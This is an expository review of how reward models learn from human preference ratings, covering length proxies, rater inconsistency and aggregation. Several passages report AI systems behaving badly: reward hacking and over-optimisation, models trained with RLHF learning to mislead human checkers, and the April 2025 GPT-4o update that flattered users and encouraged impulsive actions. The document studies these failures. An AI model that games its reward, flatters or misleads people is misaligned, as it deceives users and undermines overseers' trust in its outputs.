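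The selection is also harder to check afterwards. A developer who doubts a paid comparison can look up the prompt, both responses and the choice, and ask someone else to judge again. A vote total doesn't include the voters' reasons, and a finished model contains no list of the pages that a filter rejected. Unusually, Penedo and colleagues published their data, code and trial models, so anyone can test what their filter keeps. They describe such selection choices as "closely guarded trade secrets", and even Llama 3, whose scores they relied on, came without its training data.

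## What reward models learn to score as good

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every recorded choice was honest and correct. It learns only from the responses that raters chose and the ones they rejected. Training teaches it to favor whatever features distinguish the chosen responses in that sample, whether or not the raters cared about them. A feature that scores well only because it tended to accompany well-rated responses is called a proxy, and the best-known example is length.

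### How length takes the credit

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to residents' questions about the water supply. In each pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong, and the raters always choose the right one, regardless of length. But the base model tends to write more when it has the facts, so the right answer is longer in 90 of the pairs.

The reward model can measure length exactly but is worse at recognising accuracy. Suppose it identifies the accurate answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is longer. The pairs then divide as follows.

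| | Longer answer is right | Shorter answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer looks more accurate to the reward model | 63 | 3 |
| Shorter answer looks more accurate to the reward model | 27 | 7 |

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these choices gives an answer about 2.2 points for being longer (the natural logarithm of 90/10) and 0.85 points for looking more accurate (the natural logarithm of 70/30). When the two signals conflict, the longer answer scores higher. The longer answer was right in 27 of the 34 pairs where they conflicted, so favoring length is sensible in this sample.

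This reward model always picks the longer answer, so it is wrong whenever the shorter one is right. It would still look successful, because it would agree with the raters on 90% of new pairs from the same source. A policy trained on its scores will mostly learn to pad its answers, because padding an answer gains 2.2 points, while replacing a wrong answer with a right one of the same length gains only 0.34 points on average. The second gain is small because the reward model scores the wrong answer higher in 30% of those comparisons.

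Collecting 10,000 more pairs with the same proportions would not change these numbers. If short answers were right as often as long ones, the credit for length would fall to zero. A reward model that detected accuracy more reliably would also rely less on length.

### Testing one feature at a time

In ordinary data, a longer answer may also be more complete, so a reward model's higher score for it could be justified. To isolate the effect of features like length, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and vagueness. In one example, the plain response says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis".

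The researchers used 100 pairs per feature and took the majority choice of three people as the human preference for each pair. They then scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data. The models' rankings differed from the human majority's choice on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Some of this disagreement must come from the human judgments, because a majority of three can easily change with different raters.

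The models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and the disagreement between models and people was only about 13%. A strong preference for a surface feature therefore does not by itself show that a reward model has learned a proxy.

The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. For example, when only one response in a pair used jargon, the original raters chose it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. These results are consistent with the models having turned weak patterns in the data into strong rules, as in the length example.

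Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the pairs. These models chose the sycophantic response roughly 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models were close to that. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model may therefore add a bias that the human ratings didn't have.

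### Finding features nobody thought to test

A test like this can only find biases that researchers already suspect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to search for others. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses. This small network breaks numerical data into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then had a language model describe each feature in words, and measured how much each one changed a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for length. Across seven preference datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing.

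In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters were sensible to reject irrelevant remarks, but a reward model could learn from their choices to penalize mentions of sustainability even when users ask about it. In another dataset, raters disliked expressions of uncertainty, which could teach a model to sound sure of everything.

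In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features predict what a policy learns. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and compared its writing before and after. Differences in features between chosen and rejected responses explained about 90% of the variation in how much each feature changed. For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because many of these prompts were rare. Training made the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests and more likely to go along with users' speculative physics. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so a policy can learn proxies without one.

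Reward models also learn what developers want. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes features linked to mathematical reasoning and to privacy and respect, both of which were associated with human approval. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six qualities by training a simple classifier on each reward model's internal representation of a response. With a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier identified harmless responses 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the ordinary chat model. For correctness, the figures were 73% and 69%, so most of the information about correctness was there before preference training.

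The results for complexity and verbosity are less informative. Several unrelated models got exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity, which would happen if the classifier gave every response the more common label. Probing also can't show that a model's score depends on a piece of information, only that the model contains it.

A reward model can become better at predicting raters' choices by making more use of fairly crude signals. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored below 0.74 using the text alone. Adding length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt raised the best score to 0.84.

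### Writing with no correct answer

Creative writing is a harder test, because a reward model can't do well just by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, advertisements and other pieces in English and Chinese. It excludes pieces with serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, and pairs that differ greatly in length. Trained annotators scored each piece for creative quality from 0 to 3, and the dataset includes a pair only if at least two of three agreed on which piece was better.

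Four conventional reward models, which output only a score, picked the better piece 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance. One was designed to grade mathematics, so it was unlikely to judge poetry well. Two have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error, but leaving one out raises the average only to 53.5%. The best of the four reached 62.6% in English. Differences in taste may also explain some of the shortfall, since a new human reader wouldn't agree with the annotators on every pair.

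Three other reward models, which wrote out their reasoning before choosing, scored 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8% in English. The highest score shows that a model can learn much of what these annotators valued, but the three scores vary so much that it is hard to credit reasoning alone for that result. General language models, including some built for extended reasoning, averaged only 53.9% as judges.

Written reasoning may also have little to do with the choice that follows it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' critiques with those of human raters. When the models chose correctly, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for the weakest of the three reasoning reward models above. With only two options, a model can easily be right for a bad reason.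 However, "flawed" largely means that the critique missed the human's main points, so some of these critiques may have been reasonable alternatives.

### Values from the base model

Reward models usually start as copies of language models, so the training text discussed earlier can influence them before they are trained on any ratings. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. Even when one developer had trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same preference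 data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two families, using the same data and settings. The gap narrowed during training and largely disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons. With models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a gap remained even after 100,000. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the results cover only a few values, but they show that a reward model's score can partly reflect its developer's choice of base model, in which the raters had no say.

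### When the score rises and quality falls

A proxy does limited damage if the policy stays close to the base model. The first few extra sentences in an answer may even be useful. As β, the strength of optimisation, increases, the policy moves towards the highest-scoring responses, and more and more of these have scores that are too high. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

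The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Collecting human ratings at every step would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, scores from the smaller models kept rising, while scores from the large model peaked and then fell.

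When the policy simply picked the best of many sampled responses, this formula fitted the large model's score well:

gain in true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the base model, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls back to zero when d is 4. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula, in which the gain also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak but didn't prevent the decline after it.

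In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with DPO and related methods, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the comparisons. Training several reward models and combining their scores can help, but Oprea and Bâra note in their review of earlier work that this doesn't remove every weakness a policy can exploit.

Even a reward model that perfectly predicts raters' judgments could reward wrong answers if the raters make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people with limited time check answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the reading questions and 18% for the programming tasks. A reward model that predicted the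 ratings more accurately would not have fixed this, because the errors were in the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, and described it in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of excessive flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

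The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs ratings can favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI gave no measurements of each change's effect, so it isn't clear how much of the shift the thumbs-based reward caused.

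OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests appeared to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' short-term reactions.

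OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even if its metrics were good.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. But many users missed GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer, saying that sycophancy had not increased in its internal tests. Sycophancy is hard to remove partly because some users want a more agreeable model, even though its flattery can harm them and the people they ask about. The physics example from Dolci shows that preference data in use in 2026 could still teach sycophancy.

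### Repairs

The most direct repair is to change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to include one of the five features they studied, so that the preferred response in each new pair lacked it. Further training on these pairs cut the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had favored these two features no more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

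Movva and colleagues changed the labels instead. Users of LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, often chose a harmful reply over a refusal. Reversing up to 1,000 of these votes raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. However, the voters apparently did prefer the harmful replies, so their votes weren't errors in the same sense as in the length example. The researchers may well be right to overrule them, but doing so means deciding which preferences should count.

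Developers can also intervene during training. Bhalla and colleagues tried subtracting a feature's score from the reward, and removing from the training data the words that expressed the feature. Both methods brought formatting habits such as emoji, tables and bold text back towards their earlier levels, generally with little loss of accuracy. The results depended heavily on how well the researchers could detect the feature, and developers still have to decide which habits are unwanted.

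Another approach is to score qualities separately. A specialised scorer can be very good at a single task. Gehrmann found that a small translation metric from 2022 beat GPT-4o at judging difficult translations into German and Chinese, though it did worse on translations into English. Separate scores also let a developer see whether an answer did well for accuracy or for tone. But the developer must still decide how much each quality counts, and each scorer can rely on a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure, such as a confident tone for accuracy.

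Written rubrics can also draw on expert knowledge. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations. A rubric can require an answer to mention a dangerous drug interaction, which a general preference score might miss. But it can't reward a quality that its writers forgot, and the model that applies it may have its own biases. Wang and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they rewarded critiques for resembling human ones. Counting only how many of the human's points a critique covered encouraged reward hacking, so their measure also penalised unnecessary points.

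Expert raters can catch errors that other people find persuasive, particularly if they have time to check. But experts are expensive, and the written critiques that Wang and colleagues found useful are scarce, so the team trained another model to imitate those critiques where none existed. Expertise helps less when raters disagree about priorities, as the copy-editors who judged slop probably did.

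## What a rating says, and on whose behalf

Developers who train on ratings usually assume that each rater prefers one response to another, that the rating task reveals this preference, and that merging many ratings recovers what the raters have in common. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the first two assumptions often fail, particularly for questions about values, and that researchers should test them before debating how to merge ratings.

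The argument draws on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option changes survey results considerably, which suggests that some people otherwise invent an answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Rating tasks usually require an answer too.

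### Four kinds of response

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The usual sign is that the same person rates the same item very differently on different occasions, especially if the item offers little to have an opinion about. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such ratings or giving them less weight.

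A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so it tends to change with wording or context. One rater gave 87 and later 54 to the same non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time. A developer can learn something from such a rating about what the rater cares about, but should ask the question more carefully and not assume that the answer will carry over to other settings.

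A measurement artefact comes from the task, not from the rater's views. For example, one rater gave a reply that only repeated the user's question a 47 and then a 1, probably because they hadn't read it the first time. In such cases, the developer should fix the task or screen the raters.

A genuine preference stays fairly steady over time and across equivalent wordings of a question, fits the person's related views, and predicts what they do. Developers should train on genuine preferences. If these conflict, the conflict is real information about the raters.

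A rater can also be consistent but interpret the question differently from other raters. Some people take "helpful" to mean informative, others comforting, and others practical. Asking the same question again won't reveal this, because each person will give the same answer. Interviews can reveal it, and so can statistical comparisons of how different groups use the question. A developer who mistakes these differences in interpretation for a clash of values might build a separate model for each group when clearer instructions would have been enough.

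### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Few public datasets allow such checks, because the same person rarely rates the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that do, at least in part. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and various language models. The participants wrote their own opening messages, scored up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had scored highest. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

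Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. When they repeated the PRISM analysis with a much larger pool of pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

These rates probably overstate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so more than half compared different responses that may have deserved different scores. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected people to rate the two prompts differently.

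The researchers then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which a rater had given identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, partly because the method asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. Raters had also seen other replies next to the one they were scoring, so a plain greeting might get 10 beside three livelier ones and 100 beside three broken ones. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the 44 don't show how often raters are consistent.

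In PluriHarms, three of the seven pairs made essentially the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, and 8% of responses put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points. These two kinds of serious inconsistency, gaps of more than 30 points and wrong orderings, make up 11.6% of the 673 responses. That estimate is more credible than 36%, although one researcher alone decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

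### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

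inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as they would in a random set of prompts. For most raters, the average ratio was below 1. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters, as a developer on a budget might, and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

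The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect than the headline figures. Drawing only from the steadier half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed 17 of the 150 labels, and drawing only from the less steady half changed 11. The headline figure of 18.7% probably comes from adding these to get 28, but a developer who removed the less steady raters would change only the 17, about 11%. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Even so, filtering raters is a significant decision because it would change about one harm label in nine.

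The more consistent raters also tended to judge content as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the merged labels more lenient. But the measure may make lenient raters look inconsistent. Suppose a theme contains ten prompts, and ten prompts outside it are generally milder. A strict rater gives 100 to nine prompts in the theme and five outside it, and 0 to the rest. A lenient rater gives 100 to five in the theme and one outside it, and 0 to the rest. Both could be applying fixed standards with different thresholds, yet the strict rater's ratio is about 0.5 and the lenient rater's is about 1.3.

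### Weak preferences or none

Defenders of current practice can reply that an unstable choice is still a weak preference. If someone picks response A over B in 75% of contexts, a model can learn that they lean towards A, and the Bradley–Terry model already treats choices as probabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that the same formula also yields a weak preference when people with no opinion answer at random, or when answers shift with something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

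Random answers do limited harm in a simple case. Suppose 73% of raters who have an opinion prefer the begging notice about the lost cat, which gives a score gap of about 1. If half of all raters have no opinion and choose at random, the begging notice wins only 62% of comparisons and the gap shrinks to 0.47. The reward model still ranks the notices correctly but understates the difference. If non-attitudes were equally common for every prompt, the developer could compensate by letting the policy move further from the base model. But their frequency probably varies by prompt, so the reward model would understate some preferences more than others.

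Answers that follow an irrelevant feature are worse than random ones. If raters tend to choose whichever notice is on the left, and the begging notice is always there, it could win 62% of comparisons on position alone. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the mistake. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise, but developers can't remove every effect of wording this way.

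Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic check of raters' consistency, repeating 5% of the items, adds $250 to a $5,000 rating job. Their estimate assumes that each rater sees at least 15 to 20 repeats, with enough other items in between. They say it is not yet known whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency produces better reward models.

Developers can't easily run such checks on ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. As Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out, users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no particular reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li propose taking the two replies from models of different strength, and describing each user's choices with this formula:

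P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of people who would prefer the stronger model's reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If p is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. The developer then trains only on the choices of users with a high η. But a careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter replies would also have a low η. The filter therefore works best among people with similar standards. Cai and Li suggest grouping users first where their questions differ.

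### What people click on and what they want

A person can also make the same choice every time and regret it. Online platforms often infer preferences from behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these platforms to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it, when the guest may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

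Their model divides each user into an impulsive and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive side is likely to waste.

Suppose a resident opens a video feed and wants to watch five videos on average. Each video she wants is worth 2 to her, and every video she watches, wanted or not, takes time worth 1 to her. If p is the probability that a video triggers the impulse to watch another, she watches p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average. When p is 0.5, she watches one unwanted video, so her net benefit is 10 − 6 = 4. If the platform chooses more gripping videos and p rises to 0.8, she watches nine videos in total and gains only 1. At 0.9 she would watch 14 and lose 4, so she stops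 opening the app. The platform's engagement figures rise until she suddenly quits.

The platform could instead find better videos, so that she wants eight and still watches one extra. She again watches nine videos, but her net benefit is 7 instead of 1. Even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can't distinguish the two cases by viewing time alone. The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is debatable, since people sometimes enjoy things they hadn't planned to do.

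Deliberate ratings avoid only some of this problem. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Llama, and another was a version given a description of the participant. The researchers trained a third with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings and a fourth to adapt to each participant's own ratings. Participants preferred the two trained models.

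This is some evidence that the original ratings weren't mostly noise, because training on them produced models that the same people liked two years later. But the trained models wrote more, which may explain part of the preference. They were also more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded both traits after conversations that could be as short as two minutes. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may be harmful in the long run, an effect that an experiment lasting under an hour couldn't measure.

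### Three roles for a rater

Even when a rating is considered and stable, a developer still has to decide how much it should count. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a reply offensive. They might be wrong, their ratings might be evidence that many people would take offence, or they might have a right to a say in what the system produces. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who can't judge every case themselves and can overrule any answer they disagree with. Under evidence, raters give designers a reason to believe something about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under authority, raters have a say because they represent the wider population, much as members of a small legislature would.

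The developer's choice of role affects each step of the process. The table applies Coyne's account to judging whether a reply is offensive. Under the evidence role, the table assumes that community standards determine what is offensive.

| Step | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People likely to judge as the designers would | A representative sample of the community, or people who know its views well | A random, representative group from the population |
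| Wording | "Does this reply break our policy on offensive language?" | "Would most people in your community find this reply offensive?" | "Is this reply so offensive that the system should not be able to produce it?" |
| Validation | Agreement with the designers' own answers and among raters | Neither kind of agreement, since communities contain different views | Neither kind of agreement, since representatives may differ |
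| Aggregation | Usually a single yes or no, with disagreement treated as error | The share who say yes | A rule that people can accept as fair, such as majority vote |

Under extension, the designers could discard the 30 votes as mistakes. Under evidence, they would record that 30% of the community objects. Under authority, a simple majority would allow the reply, though a different voting rule might give more weight to the people the reply insults. If offensiveness were instead an objective fact, the designers should recruit people who are good at recognising it, and agreement among raters would again be a sensible check.

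Coyne finds all three roles in practice. OpenAI said it was aligning InstructGPT to its own researchers' preferences, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In a 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, which Coyne considers closer to evidence. His examples of authority include jury learning, a 2022 method in which a developer decides which groups' judgements count and in what proportions. That example is debatable, because the developer's control over the jury's composition limits its independence.

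Combining the roles can defeat the purpose of each. A company that removes raters for disagreeing with it can't also claim that they represent the public. Making that claim anyway may make it appear to share responsibility for the system's behaviour while it keeps control. Vague instructions can also confuse the roles. OpenAI asked raters to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which a rater could judge by company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters agree so little. He doesn't test this, but a researcher could do so by having three groups rate the same replies, with each group told to use a different one of these standards.

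### Who the raters are

A rating's roles as evidence and as authority both depend on who gives it. PRISM made an unusual effort to be representative, with samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Its participants still skew towards White, Western and English-speaking people, and all of them came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. PluriHarms also recruited its participants through Prolific.

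In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured how ratings differ between social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so many were likely to be objectionable.

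Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9% more sensitive and about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated them 58% higher on sensitivity and 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages probably refer to odds, not average scores, because they come from a regression that estimates the odds of giving a higher rating. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above some level of toxicity, a man whose odds are 18% lower has a 45% chance. Groups can differ in this way even when their own members disagree widely. For toxicity, raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political side scored only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1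 is perfect.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often tended to give higher harm ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The prompts ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, which limits how much traits can explain. Even so, a rater's background is a poor guide to that person's judgements. Safety models predicted those judgements better when the researchers adapted them to each rater's own ratings.

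In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on each participant's own ratings did only slightly better than the one trained on everybody's. Participants may have largely shared the same tastes, their tastes may have changed in two years, or an average of about 46 ratings per person may be too few to learn from. Giving a model a written description of the user was less effective than either kind of training, and a summary of the user's preferences worked about as well as basic demographic details.

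Group differences in ratings carry over into trained models. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the models' emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, and using White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by a similar amount. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. The method of combining conflicting ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

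However, the researchers measured these outcomes with another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they still represent one standard of emotional awareness. Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they might also have rated the resulting models more highly than GPT-4o-mini did. The researchers could have tested this by asking each group to judge the models trained on its own ratings.

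### Choosing a role

Coyne argues that the right role depends mainly on what would make an answer correct. If the answer is true whatever anyone thinks, as with a medication dosage, developers should treat ratings as evidence of a fact. If a community's attitudes settle the matter, as with offensiveness, ratings are evidence of those attitudes. If reasonable people persistently disagree and neither facts nor shared standards settle the question, developers must choose between extension and authority. Ownership and clear responsibility favor leaving the decision with the company, while democratic legitimacy favors giving it to representatives. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone to its designers but give representatives a say in whether it takes sides on political controversies.

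The advice about facts works only if the raters are competent. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of judging a dosage correctly, a majority will be right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure further. Confident but wrong answers can make raters this unreliable, so designers need to test raters' knowledge before counting their votes.

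Tone is also less clearly the company's own business than Coyne suggests. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering also made it encourage impulsive actions. A company may reasonably decide whether its chatbot uses exclamation marks, but whether it flatters also matters to its users and the people they deal with.

To measure offensiveness, someone has to decide which community to ask. The general public could answer differently from the people a reply insults, and a larger sample of either group won't show whose answer should count. Even an accurate estimate that 30% of a community takes offence doesn't settle whether a chatbot should produce the reply. Someone also has to decide how much offence to accept, and that decision might belong to the designers or to representatives.

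Coyne mainly recommends dividing ratings into separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and method of aggregation. The results of Ali and colleagues partly support this. Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, 21% were also rated toxic, which a single overall score would hide. Training against toxicity alone reduced toxicity more than training for both qualities did (0.243 compared with 0.159). But it also improved emotional awareness almost as much as training for emotional awareness did (0.068 compared with 0.083), so separate ratings don't necessarily produce separate effects.

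Coyne acknowledges that somebody must still weight the separate scores, and says developers should ask who ought to set the weights, just as they ask who ought to supply the ratings. To answer, the company has to say whether the weights reflect its own judgement, evidence about the public or a decision by the public's representatives, though this doesn't determine what the weights should be.

How a developer should treat inconsistent raters also depends on their role. Repeating items compares raters only with themselves, so it is a fair check in all three roles, including those where Coyne warns against testing whether raters agree with each other. A developer can reasonably drop an inconsistent rater who is standing in for the designers or reporting a fact, but dropping an inconsistent representative removes someone's vote. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient.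 Ghafouri and colleagues found that background hardly predicted inconsistency, so the remaining raters could still match the census but be stricter than the original group. It would be fairer to give inconsistent representatives more time and information and ask them again, as deliberating panels do.

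## The voting rule hidden in reward learning

Even raters who are careful, consistent and entitled to a say will disagree, and a developer who trains one reward model on their choices must combine them into one score per response. Elections combine conflicting votes in the same way, so researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to identify the developer's rule. Developers rarely choose this rule deliberately, because it follows from the Bradley–Terry loss.

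Suppose a resident asks an AI system whether the council should close the high street to cars. Response A recommends the closure. Response B sets out both sides, and response C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. The developer collects the same number of choices for each pair of responses and fits a reward model to those choices.

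| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

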